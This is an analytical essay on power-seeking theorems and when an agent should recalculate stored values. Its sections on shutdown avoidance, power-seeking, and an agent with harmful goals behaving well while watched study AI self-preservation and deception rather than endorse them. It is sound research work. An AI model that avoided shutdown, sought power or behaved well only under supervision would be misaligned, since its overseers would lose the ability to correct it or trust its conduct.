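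If defenders of the theorems accept this conclusion, the danger seems easy to avoid, since designers could give every agent a Dreamland. If they reply that a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, they have given up on counting states, and they can no longer use the number of states on each side to predict whether an agent would avoid shutdown either.

In the two-door example from the start of this section, suppose there are 3 final states outside Dreamland and 997 inside. With independent rewards, the best state is inside Dreamland with probability 99.7%. But if the agent cares about paperclips, diamonds or anything else outside, every state in Dreamland is worth the same to it. Those states then count as one, and the probability falls to 1/4. A defender can therefore argue that we should count only outcomes that differ in ways that are likely to matter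 for the agent's goals. Counted this way, Dreamland is hardly better than shutdown, and most goals about the outside world still favour staying out of both.

This reply seems to me to work, but it requires an assumption about what agents want, because we need one to decide which states count as different. The theorems were attractive because they appeared to need no such assumption. It is a fairly mild assumption for agents that people build to do useful work in the world, since their goals presumably concern the world.

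Designers also couldn't rely on Dreamland for an agent that did enjoy it. Thorstad stipulates that the agent can't affect anything outside once it enters. But a real Dreamland would run on a computer, so an agent that wanted to stay as long as possible would have a reason to secure the computer's power supply before entering.

### Relabelled goals and learned goals

The third objection is the most serious. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, the two spots in the left room at 2 each, and the two in the right room at 1 each. It will shut down. Most ways of reassigning these values among the five outcomes would make it do something else, but it acts on the values it has. The other assignments matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

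Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If we swap the numbers, he robs her. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways of assigning the four numbers make a crime his favourite option. None of this makes him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't assign the numbers at random. He expects an intelligent agent with reasonably good, if imperfect, training to learn likewise that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

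Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that some relabellings may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they say it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward seeking power in harmful ways.

Krakovna and Kramar offer a stronger reply because they count only goals that fit the training rewards. If training doesn't cover shutdown, good training on everything else doesn't obviously rule out goals that favour avoiding shutdown. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that training could even strengthen harmful goals. An agent with such goals that expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour would behave well while they were watching. It would then earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goals that had led it to behave well. But this argument assumes an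 agent that already has harmful goals and understands its situation, so it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

Krakovna and Kramar's result has a similar gap, because many goals can fit the same training rewards without being equally likely to result from training. Thorstad's childhood was consistent with him valuing honesty until his fortieth birthday and not afterwards, but people don't grow up to have values like that. Learners extend what they have learned to new cases in some ways far more often than in others. To predict whether a trained agent will avoid shutdown, we would have to know which ways are more likely under its training method, and we can't learn that by counting the goals that fit the data.

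## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown

Turner's theorems assume that an agent's goal is a reward for each state, added up or averaged over time. Decision theory doesn't need that assumption, because it allows any utility function over complete outcomes. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to study Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent who maximises expected utility and whose desires are unknown. Gallow counts a means as convergent if Sia, given n options, chooses it with a probability greater than 1/n. This threshold is low, since with ten options a probability of 11% is enough.

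Gallow asks what Sia would pursue, not what she would benefit from having. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his own ends, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take time he would rather keep, and he might well fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get rich with few drawbacks, but this already assumes something about Sia's desires, because a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want.

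### Drawing desires at random

Gallow represents Sia's desires by giving each possible world a score for how well it satisfies them. A world here is a complete way things could turn out, as far as she knows. We draw the scores at random, under three assumptions:

- Every world has the same expected score, μ.
- A score is as likely to be a given amount above μ as the same amount below it.
- The scores are independent, so learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about the others.

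He also usually assumes that a world includes which act Sia chose, so two different acts can't lead to the same world. He calls such decisions "grand world" decisions. He makes this assumption to avoid ruling out in advance that Sia cares about the acts themselves. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might also dislike interrupting the calculation to destroy humanity.

In a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. For example, if she can only shut down or keep running, and has nothing to decide afterwards, she is equally likely to choose either. Biases appear only when she has more options or further choices to make.

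### Three biases

Suppose an agent, Sia, has three possible acts. One leads to a single world for certain, and each of the others leads to one of four worlds with equal probability. The expected utility of an uncertain act is the average of four independent scores, so high and low scores partly cancel and the average tends to be close to the mean, μ. The certain act's expected utility is a single score, which is more often far from μ. If the scores all come from the same normal distribution, the certain act is the best of the three about 40% of the time, and each uncertain act about 30%. The certain act is also the most likely to be the worst.

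In general, with normally distributed scores, the probability that Sia chooses act A in a grand world decision rises with

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²), summing over all worlds W

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if she does A. This quantity is 1 for the certain act and 1/2 for each of the others. Gallow describes the result as a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The bias has a limit, because every act keeps a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% when there are three.

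Sia also tends to choose acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for five days and can either take that day's prize or wait for the next. If her scores for the prizes are independent and come from the same distribution, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

Gallow finds this bias under both of the main theories of how to choose in stages. A "resolute" agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what she will want to do later and takes that as given. The two can behave very differently. Suppose a flawless predictor gave Sia 100 paperclips yesterday if it foresaw that she would hand one back tomorrow. Unless she gives up 90 paperclips today, she will hear the prediction before tomorrow's choice and will then have no reason to hand one back. If she is sophisticated and treats her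 own choices as evidence about the prediction, she gives up the 90 to stay ignorant and expects to end up with 9. If she is resolute, she gives up nothing today, hands one back tomorrow and keeps 99. Good's theorem doesn't apply here because her choice is correlated with the prediction. In the prize game, however, both kinds of agent usually wait.

The remaining bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. If she keeps them, she will get whichever she now prefers of "keep and get a" and "keep and get b." If she changes them, she will get "change and get a." Two of these three worlds require keeping her desires, so if her scores for all three are drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. The argument in *A timing problem for instrumental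 convergence* doesn't affect this calculation, because she judges both futures by her present desires.

Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions, but not all. Suppose Sia wants only to press the left-hand button as often as possible, but each press makes her want to press the right-hand button instead. Pressing that one restores her original goal, so she can't pursue that goal without repeatedly losing it.

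### Why survival and resources are missing

A bias towards having more choices need not imply a bias towards survival, as Gallow shows with a game of Russian roulette. In each round, the agent, Sia, can take a safe option that ends the game, or pull the trigger and face a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, ten plans begin with a shot and one begins with the safe option. A resolute Sia who is equally likely to favour any plan will therefore pull the trigger with probability 10/11. A sophisticated Sia is more cautious, but Gallow says she is still more likely than not to pull it.

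The other goals on Bostrom's list are no better supported. Sia can't easily predict what she will choose once she is more intelligent, or what a new technology will lead to, so pursuing intelligence or technology may leave more to chance. Even a bias toward an act may not make the act likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but any particular person is unlikely to say either.

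These negative results depend heavily on the independence assumption. In a grand world decision, getting chocolate by car and getting it on foot are different worlds, and Sia's scores for them are unrelated. Sampling scores this way will almost never produce an agent like the shopper, who wants chocolate and hardly cares how she gets it, yet she is the kind of agent for whom keys are useful. It is reasonable to allow that Sia may care about her own acts, but it is a much stronger assumption that her feelings about different routes to the same result are unrelated. If similar worlds had similar scores, the bias against chance would also weaken, because high and low scores would cancel out less when averaged.

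### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney does not assume independence. He describes a situation as a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, and ends in outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice, possibly by tossing a coin. Each strategy produces a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. A position in the tree is therefore worth as much as the best lottery available from it. For example, having the keys gives the shopper the lottery of driving as well as the lottery of walking to the kiosk.

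Tarsney assumes a finite number of outcomes, at least three, and draws the agent's utility function from any distribution that meets these conditions:

- It is symmetric, so swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't make an assignment any more or less likely.
- It is regular, so no range of possible utility functions has zero probability if it has any volume.
- It gives zero probability to utility functions that rate all outcomes equally, since such an agent would have no goals.

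If two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if the agent, choosing between a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked position, is always at least as likely to take the higher one. The ranking is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to take the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it always does so with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

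Tarsney then considers four ways in which position X could give an agent more power than position Y.

| Kind of power | X has more power than Y if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and at least one more | Strictly but not absolutely convergent |
| Interiority | X offers all of Y's lotteries, and also every small change to them | Absolutely convergent |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion would hold after relabelling the outcomes in Y's lotteries | Weakly but not strictly convergent |
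| Permuted interiority | interiority would hold after relabelling the outcomes in Y's lotteries | Strictly but not absolutely convergent |

Under inclusion, an agent at X can do anything it could have done at Y, so it never prefers Y. Some utility functions rank one of the extra lotteries at X as the best, and regularity gives those functions positive probability, so the agent is more likely to prefer X than Y. Under interiority, the agent at X can also improve on the best lottery at Y by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Every agent with any preferences over outcomes therefore strictly prefers X, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

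Relabelling outcomes weakens these conclusions. Suppose that going up gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into one of the two available from going down, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But the extra lottery benefits only agents that prefer the second outcome to the first, and they would have gone down anyway. Agents that prefer the first outcome go up, and the two preferences are equally likely.

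Permuted interiority gives an option an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose it. Suppose there are three outcomes. Option Y gives the first a probability of 80% and the other two 10% each, while option X offers any lottery that gives the second at least 70%. An agent that wants only the first outcome will choose Y. But X is favoured by four of the six simple goals on which an agent is content with either one outcome or two, with no preference between them.

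Several of Bostrom's means fit these definitions. A dead agent has only one lottery available, so if a living agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, survival gives it more power by inclusion. Free information never reduces the set of available lotteries, by the reasoning behind Good's theorem. Money, energy and computing power might improve an agent's chances no matter what it wants, which would give it more power by interiority, but Tarsney admits that this involves a good deal of idealisation.

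Gallow objects that definitions of this general kind make the usefulness of power trivial. If "power" means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then it is useful, but cost-free birthday candles are never a disadvantage either. Tarsney replies that even his simplest theorems show something about the risks agents will accept for power. He concedes that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities, so one position will rarely include everything another offers.

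Tarsney and Gallow also describe outcomes differently, which accounts for much of their disagreement about survival. Tarsney's argument requires "dead" and "alive but idle" to lead to the same outcomes. If outcomes include what the agent did, as Gallow's worlds do, no lottery is available to both a dead agent and a living one, so neither agent's set of available lotteries can include the other's.

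### Why some options have no ranking

Could a better definition of power rank every pair of positions? Tarsney proves that none can, if the ranking also has to predict what random agents will choose. His proof compares two options, shown here with three outcomes:

- Remove one: the agent rules out any one outcome, and the other two have a probability of 1/2 each.
- Favour one: the agent raises any one outcome to 3/5, and the other two have a probability of 1/5 each.

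If the agent is content with two of the three outcomes, so that the utilities are 1, 1 and 0, removing the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while favouring a good one gives it 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. If the agent is content with only one outcome, so that the utilities are 1, 0 and 0, removing a bad outcome gives it 1/2 and favouring the good one gives it 3/5. The agent therefore does better by removing an outcome in the first case but by favouring one in the second.

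Both kinds of agent are compatible with the symmetry condition, since we can leave completely open which outcomes the agent likes. To satisfy regularity as well, we can construct a distribution for each kind of agent that gives that kind a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% over all other utility functions. A random agent then almost certainly removes an outcome under one distribution and almost certainly favours an outcome under the other. Whether a complete ranking places one option above the other or ranks them equal, some permitted distribution will contradict it.

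One natural measure of an agent's power takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent can give each set, and averages these probabilities. The average is about 0.69 for removing one outcome and 0.65 for favouring one. An agent that is content with only one outcome will still choose favouring, although it gives the agent less power by this measure.

More generally, let the agent's best outcome be worth 1, its worst 0 and the other one m. Removing one is worth (1 + m)/2 and favouring one is worth (3 + m)/5, so the agent removes an outcome if m is more than 1/3. An agent that likes most outcomes gains more by avoiding a bad one than by making a good one more likely, and the reverse is true if it likes only a few. If we draw the three utilities independently and uniformly, the agent removes an outcome two times out of three. We can get a prediction like this by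 assuming a particular distribution, but not knowing the agent's goals gives us no reason to choose one distribution over another.

### When an agent could have nearly everything

Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Any agent that has it can get its best outcome, so no other position can be worth more. In the example above, both the easily pleased agent and the demanding one would value absolute power at 1, and the demanding one would swap either of the other options for it.

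Certainty of this kind is probably impossible in practice, but Tarsney shows that almost absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries produce only small changes in expected utility. Suppose an agent can choose any of the three outcomes and get it with probability 0.99, with the rest split between the other two. For every agent with any preferences, this power is better than favouring one outcome. Removing one outcome is better only if the agent's second-best outcome is worth at least about 99% as much as its best, in which case the agent already has nearly everything it wants.

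The risk of failure can still deter an agent from seeking power. Suppose a failed attempt to gain absolute power leads to the agent's worst outcome, and the alternative, favouring one outcome, is worth between 0.6 and 0.8. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above that value. An agent with no influence, facing three equally likely outcomes, would need a chance between 1/3 and 2/3, depending on m. Tarsney thinks the most useful next step would be to work out how often agents would seek power when their chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for them. This would require well-founded assumptions about both their goals and the risks.

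If even the strongest agents have many rivals, as people do now, none of them can expect anything close to absolute power. Seeking more power can be dangerous and can rule out other good things, such as a quiet private life. Each option then offers some lotteries that the others don't, and such options often can't be ranked by power. We may therefore be able to predict much less from convergence about agents in such a world than about a single agent that could overpower everyone else.

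An agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with anything the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. But if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could be sure of getting their choice only if the others couldn't block it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power involves taking it from others.

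### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin objects to an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, the claim that gathering extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. An action might seem to promote a goal if it makes success more likely, but we have to say more likely than what. If we compare the action with doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even for a job candidate who will be hired as long as he leaves the committee alone. Suppose we instead compare it with what the candidate would otherwise have done. If a letter to either the head of department or the dean would guarantee him the job, and he would write to one if he didn't write to the other, then neither letter promotes his goal.

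Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Writing to the head of department promotes the candidate's goal compared with writing to the college president, who would turn him down. Bostrom's claim needs an alternative too. Gathering extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if agents often have to choose between the two, and a basic income for every agent would prevent that. Gathering extreme rather than moderate resources would be more worrying, but it doesn't promote every goal. A dollar buys a stick of gum as reliably as a million dollars does, and becoming a billionaire would defeat the goal of being middle class.

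Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. Owning more dollars doesn't make the world more like one in which he has gum. But picking up car keys doesn't make it more like one in which the shopper has chocolate either, so this account by itself leaves out many ordinary means. Sharadin notes that its defenders usually combine it with probability, which again raises the question of what to compare.

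Bostrom could answer that modest goals can still call for endless resources, as with the machine that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. This doesn't help with the gum, which Sharadin wants right now, but it might apply to many goals without a deadline. Sharadin also replies that even for open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, having vast resources may be better than having moderate ones, but trying to get them is harder and can fail in worse ways. Gallow makes the same point about becoming a billionaire, and it seems right. It counts against Bostrom's wording more than against Gallow's or Tarsney's theorems, because expected utility always compares an act with its alternatives and includes the chance of failure.

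### What ignorance about goals leaves out

All three philosophers agree with Thorstad that catastrophe doesn't follow just from an agent being rational and having unknown goals. Gallow and Tarsney both find some truth in the convergence thesis but assess its importance differently. Gallow argues against the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, so he stresses that a small bias doesn't make catastrophe likely. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

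Gallow and Tarsney both treat random goals only as a starting assumption. Gallow thinks it reasonable to expect that an agent trained for a task will be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other possible desire, but he sets this aside for the sake of argument. Tarsney says that he himself has given no reason to regard the goals of actual AI agents as close to random.

Even a little knowledge of how an agent was trained can outweigh the biases we would predict if we knew nothing about its goals. In the game with five prizes, if we know nothing about Sia's goals, we should expect her to wait with 80% probability. If her training makes it 90% likely that the first prize is her favourite, that probability falls to 10%, however many other prizes there are. Training could equally make her more likely to wait than if her goals were random.

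The same applies to an aversion to seeking power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it, so the two possibilities roughly balance and the weaker forms of convergence may still hold. But developers can upset this balance by training an agent to avoid certain acts or by rewarding it for making money or winning contests.

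Knowing how an agent was trained could also help predict some of the choices that Tarsney's theorem leaves open. If training produced an agent that is satisfied with any result above a fixed standard, and most results meet that standard, the agent will tend to guard against the few that don't. If the agent instead cares only about getting the highest possible score, it will give up more for a chance at that score.

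## When a stored value should give way to a fresh calculation

An agent that worked out its best choice from scratch every time would rarely finish, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* compares the number of plans to the number of sentences someone could type in 100 letters. The Bellman equation avoids listing whole plans, but the number of states also grows quickly. If the shopper keeps track of 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the car has petrol and whether the shop is open, her world has more than a billion possible states.

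People reuse earlier conclusions. Yudkowsky points out that a human planner doesn't examine each plan that begins with shooting herself in the foot. She has already decided that this is a bad idea in general, so she rules out all such plans at once. Similarly, someone who finds a banknote picks it up without first comparing everything she could buy with it. Each of these conclusions is a stored value, an estimate of instrumental value that an agent keeps from earlier calculation or experience and reuses without recalculating. Yudkowsky uses the programmers' term, "cached value."

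### Learning a value without a world model

An agent can store instrumental values that it never calculated from a world model. Sutton and Barto explain the main method in another chapter of their textbook, *Temporal-Difference Learning*. The agent keeps a number V(s) for each state, which is its current estimate of that state's value. Whenever it moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward R, it changes the number for s:

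V(s) ← V(s) + α × [R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

- the arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V(s);
- α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each experience moves the estimate;
- the part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that includes what has just happened.

Sutton and Barto's example is a drive home from work, in which the value of each state is the number of minutes still to go. As the driver leaves the highway, she expects another 15 minutes, but then she gets stuck behind a slow truck. Ten minutes after leaving the highway, she expects another 10, which makes 20 minutes from the highway exit. The error is 20 − 15 = 5 minutes. If the step size α is 1/2 and the discount factor γ is 1, she raises her estimate for the highway exit to 17.5 minutes.

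She can do this while she is still behind the truck. The journey from the exit ends up taking 23 minutes, 8 more than estimated, and a driver who learned only on arrival would then raise the estimate by half the difference, from 15 to 19. Learning from later estimates also lets her reuse what she already knows. If her office moves to a new building but she still joins the highway at the same place, her estimate from there is as good as ever, so one drive from the new car park to the highway gives her a reasonable idea of the whole journey.

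The method needs no world model because the agent uses only the state it reached, but this also lets its stored values go out of date. Suppose the household robot has learned that setting off by car is worth 0.75, being at the shop is worth 0.8, and walking to the kiosk is worth 0.3. Its α is 0.1. The shop then stops selling chocolate. On the first wasted trip, the stored value of setting off by car rises to 0.755, because the robot reaches the shop and still rates it at 0.8. The robot then finds the shelf empty and lowers the value of the shop to 0.72. The next trip lowers the value of setting off, but only slightly. If the car never breaks down, the robot makes 21 wasted trips before that value falls below 0.3 and it walks to the kiosk instead.

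With an α of 1/2, the agent would make only four wasted trips. But it would overreact to bad luck, since two empty shelves in a row would cut its estimate of a good shop from 0.8 to 0.2.

A robot that plans from a world model can adjust without wasted trips. When it hears that the shop has stopped selling chocolate, it sets the probability of finding chocolate there to 0 and recalculates. Driving is now worth 0.03, so it walks. The robot with only stored values can't use the news, because none of its numbers represents that probability. It has the same problem when the goal changes. If the owner now wants bread, the planning robot can replace the reward and keep everything it knows about roads and shops. The other robot has to relearn its value of 0.8, because that number combines the reward with the probability of getting it.

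Planning takes more computation than temporal-difference learning because the planner has to consider every state that might come next, while the temporal-difference learner uses only the state that did come next. The planner's answers are also only as good as its world model. Researchers call planning from a world model "model-based" and learning without one "model-free," and psychologists use the same distinction to explain habits in animals and people.

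### Where the shortcut breaks down

Yudkowsky uses a car door to show when an agent should drop a stored value. Someone who wants to drive to the supermarket has to get into her car, but she wouldn't rip off the door with a steam shovel to do it. Getting into the car usually leads to reaching the shop, but getting in this way would not. He calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction," a programmers' term for a simplification that sometimes fails to hide the details underneath. When that happens, the agent should "compute out the actual expected utility." People do this easily in everyday life, but in abstract philosophy, he says, they start to think that calling something useful commits them to pursuing it even when it no longer leads to what they want.

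This seems right about what stored values are for, but it doesn't specify when an agent should check them. An agent can't always see that a stored value has failed without thinking about the case, and if it thought through every case, storing the value wouldn't save it any thinking.

### What a calculation is worth

Decision theory can treat thinking as one more action, which uses resources and has an expected benefit. In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay and colleagues trace this idea to James Matheson, who drew on Ronald Howard's theory of the value of information and noted in 1968 that choosing what to compute is itself a decision problem. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea around 1990. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), they defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from that computation and any that follow,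 minus the value of the resources they use. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), which summarizes a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book, lists two kinds of pointless computation: those that take more time than they are worth and those that can't change the choice.

For an agent with a stored value, this gives a simple rule. It should recalculate when

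q × L > c

- q is the chance that the stored choice is wrong;
- L is the expected utility the agent loses by acting on the stored choice if it is wrong;
- c is the cost of thinking, measured on the same scale.

Suppose the shopper drives out of habit. If the shop is empty, driving gives her a 0.03 chance of chocolate, while walking to the kiosk would give her 0.3, so the habit lowers her chance by 0.27. She could tell whether the shop is empty by thinking for a minute, perhaps by working out whether today is a public holiday, but the delay is as bad for her as a 0.02 drop in her chance. If q is the probability she gives to the shop being empty, she should think when q × 0.27 is more than 0.02, which is when q is above about 0.074. If q is 1%, thinking would raise her chance by only 0.0027, so she should just drive.

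If the chance is 20%, as in the original example, thinking is worth 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.054 before subtracting for the time and effort it takes. The phone call to the shop was worth the same, because it answered the same question. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) makes this connection, describing the result of thinking as internal information.

The rule assumes that thinking changes only the agent's beliefs, which isn't always true. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same comparison of benefits and drawbacks to software agents that operate a computer through its screen. When such an agent uses a tool to work something out, the tool may also click buttons.

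### Signs that a stored value has failed

An agent seldom knows q or L exactly and has to estimate them. It should raise its estimate of q, the chance of an error, when its goals or the facts have changed or the method is unusual. It should raise its estimate of L, the loss from an error, when the stakes are high or the action is irreversible.

- The agent's goals have changed. Driving to the shop was the right habit for someone who cared only about chocolate. If the shopper now wants exercise as well, the walk to the kiosk may be better.
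- The facts have changed, as when the radio reports an earthquake. An agent can also get a warning from its own errors. A temporal-difference learner calculates an error at every step anyway, and in a stable world these errors should average out to about zero once it has learned. A long run of errors in the same direction suggests that something is different.
- The agent would get the means in an unusual way. The shopper learned what keys are worth on days when she took them off a hook. Her estimate doesn't apply to buying a new set from a locksmith for all her money.
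- The stakes are high. The brother may have given penicillin many times and think there is only one chance in a thousand that his sister has a fatal allergy to it. If she does, giving it costs her the 0.3 chance of survival she would have without it, so checking is worth 0.0003 on a scale where her life is worth 1. That is a small number, but a minute spent reading her medical records costs far less.
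- The act is irreversible. Someone who drives to an empty shop can do something else tomorrow. If she sells her car because the shop was empty, she loses every later trip too. Stored values are also less reliable here, because an agent can't learn by repetition what happens after an act that it can do only once.

### Deciding whether to decide

To use the rule, an agent must estimate q, L and c, which takes thought. It could first consider whether making those estimates is worthwhile, but that takes thought too, and so on without end.

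Treating the choice of what to compute as one big decision problem doesn't help much, because that problem is usually much harder than the original one. *Learning to select computations* describes it as a Markov decision process in which the states are the agent's possible beliefs and each action is a computation that uses time or other resources. A solution would tell the agent exactly what to think about and when to stop, but Russell and Wefald recognised that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* adds that an agent can still do better by giving some thought to what to compute than by giving none or trying to choose perfectly.

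Many systems use a one-step, or "myopic," estimate of how much a single computation would help if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. They stop when no single computation looks worthwhile, which can be too early. Suppose the shopper would walk to the kiosk only if she worked out both that the shop is low on chocolate and that the kiosk has just had a delivery. Neither conclusion alone would change her mind, so neither calculation looks worth doing, even if doing both would be.

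Designers can also decide before the agent starts when it should recalculate. They can set a time limit, or have the system learn from many earlier problems which calculations tend to be useful. They can also build in triggers, such as recalculating a route after any news about the destination. In an approach known as bounded optimality, the designer looks for the program that performs best given the machine's speed and memory, whether or not that program reasons about how to use its time.

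All these methods end the regress with something the agent does without first calculating whether to do it. An agent with limited time therefore can't replace all its stored habits with fresh calculations, since it needs at least one habit for deciding when to calculate.

### The optimizer's curse

The rule also assumes that recalculation gives the right answer. Suppose instead that the shopper's reasoning about the shop is wrong 20% of the time, whether the shop is empty or not. If the shop has chocolate, driving gives her 0.93 and walking gives her 0.3, so walking by mistake costs her 0.63. Recalculating is now worthwhile only if

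q × 0.8 × 0.27 − (1 − q) × 0.2 × 0.63 > 0.02

This requires q to be above about 0.43, compared with 0.074 when her reasoning was perfect. If the shop is much less likely to be empty, she should follow her habit without stopping to think.

Unreliable estimates do more harm when the agent compares many options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, proved that the option with the highest estimate should be expected to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. Picking the highest estimate favours options that are good, but it also favours options whose estimates happen to be too high. In their illustration, three options are all worth exactly 0, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the agent expects 0.85 and gets 0. With 30 options, according to *The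 Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, the average shortfall is about 2.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace well-tested habits with new plans. Suppose an agent knows from long experience that its routine is worth 1. It thinks of 30 new plans, all actually worth 0, and estimates each one with the same errors as before. The best-looking plan will seem better than the routine more than 99% of the time, so the agent almost always switches and loses 1. With only three new plans, this would happen about 40% of the time.

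*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says that the curse is excessive optimism, which doesn't always lead to bad decisions. If the options are similar in advance and their estimates are equally unreliable, the highest estimate is still the best bet. The choice goes wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box contains 50 coins, and its label is exact. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of these labels is 60, but each of the nine boxes contains 45 coins.

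The standard remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of new plans follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the errors have variance σ². If a plan's raw estimate is V, the corrected estimate is

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (V − m)

If new plans are worth 0 on average, with τ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the agent should multiply each raw estimate by 0.2. A new plan would then need a raw estimate above 5 to beat a routine worth 1, and an estimate that high would almost never occur among 30 plans.

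This adjustment works only if the agent knows how much the true values of plans vary and how large its own errors are. Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* were unsure where the agent would get this knowledge, and an adjustment based on the wrong figures will give wrong answers. The problem is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest. In a 2007 correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the average disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

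The curse can affect stored values too. An agent that solves the Bellman equation with noisy estimates takes the highest one at each state, so it tends to overrate the state. It then uses the inflated value to rate earlier states. *Temporal difference learning* (2021), a set of notes on Sutton and Barto's book, describes a remedy called double Q-learning. The agent keeps two separate sets of estimates and uses one to choose an action and the other to estimate that action's value. The lucky errors that made the action look best in one set don't appear in the other, so the estimate isn't inflated. People can do something similar by asking someone who had no part in choosing a plan to estimate its value.

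### The case for keeping rules

Errors that always favour the person calculating don't cancel out over many calculations, as random errors tend to. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that humans have such a bias, because they evolved to believe sincerely that they are seeking power for the good of others, and to use it for themselves once they have it. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware." If someone concludes that everyone would benefit from her taking control, her conclusion is therefore little evidence that they would.

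As an invented example, suppose taking power would really help everyone in one case out of a thousand. People recognise all of these cases, but also reach the same conclusion in 5% of the others. When people conclude that taking power would help everyone, they are then right only about 2% of the time. Thinking harder won't help if the extra thought has the same bias.

Yudkowsky therefore recommends rules such as never cheating to gain power, even when it really would benefit the whole tribe. He doesn't limit the rule to cases where cheating only seems to benefit the tribe, because people would reply that in their case the benefit is real.

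Philosophers test such rules with stories in which someone can save five people from a train only by pushing one person into its path. One could reply that no human could be that certain of the facts. Yudkowsky considers this a dodge, because people do face choices of this kind. Any legal system that convicts criminals will also imprison some innocent people, so it implies an answer to how many are acceptable. He still tries to follow the usual prohibitions.

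He keeps these rules because of their consequences and doesn't regard them as terminal values. To illustrate, he imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate how much they harm others when they benefit themselves. They would need a rule that the ends do not prohibit the means, because without it they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

As a reader pointed out under the essay, the utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare had already discussed this at length. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, which their upbringing has made into firm habits. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone affected. They need critical thinking to choose their principles and to resolve conflicts between them. Hare imagined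 an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could use critical thinking for everything, and a "prole" who could only follow intuitions. Real people are in between. They often lack time or information, and they easily persuade themselves that a convenient exception is justified, so Hare thought they should usually follow their principles and feel reluctant to break them.

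Rules also help people predict what an agent will do. If Alice had known that the paperclip machine kept its promises without recalculating, she could have trusted its promise of a reward, and the machine would not have needed to change its utility function.

### When to calculate and when to keep the rule

Yudkowsky's two essays are compatible. A rule against acting on certain calculations is itself a means, and its value depends on how reliable those calculations are. Nobody has a motive to persuade herself that the supermarket is empty, so the shopper can safely trust her reasoning about the keys. The same is true of the brother checking for an allergy. A fresh calculation should override the stored value in cases like these, where the agent has a specific reason to doubt the stored value, can calculate accurately, and has nothing to gain from one answer over another. The rule should hold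 when the calculation supports something the agent wanted anyway, when many others have made the same calculation and been wrong, or when people are relying on the agent to keep the rule.

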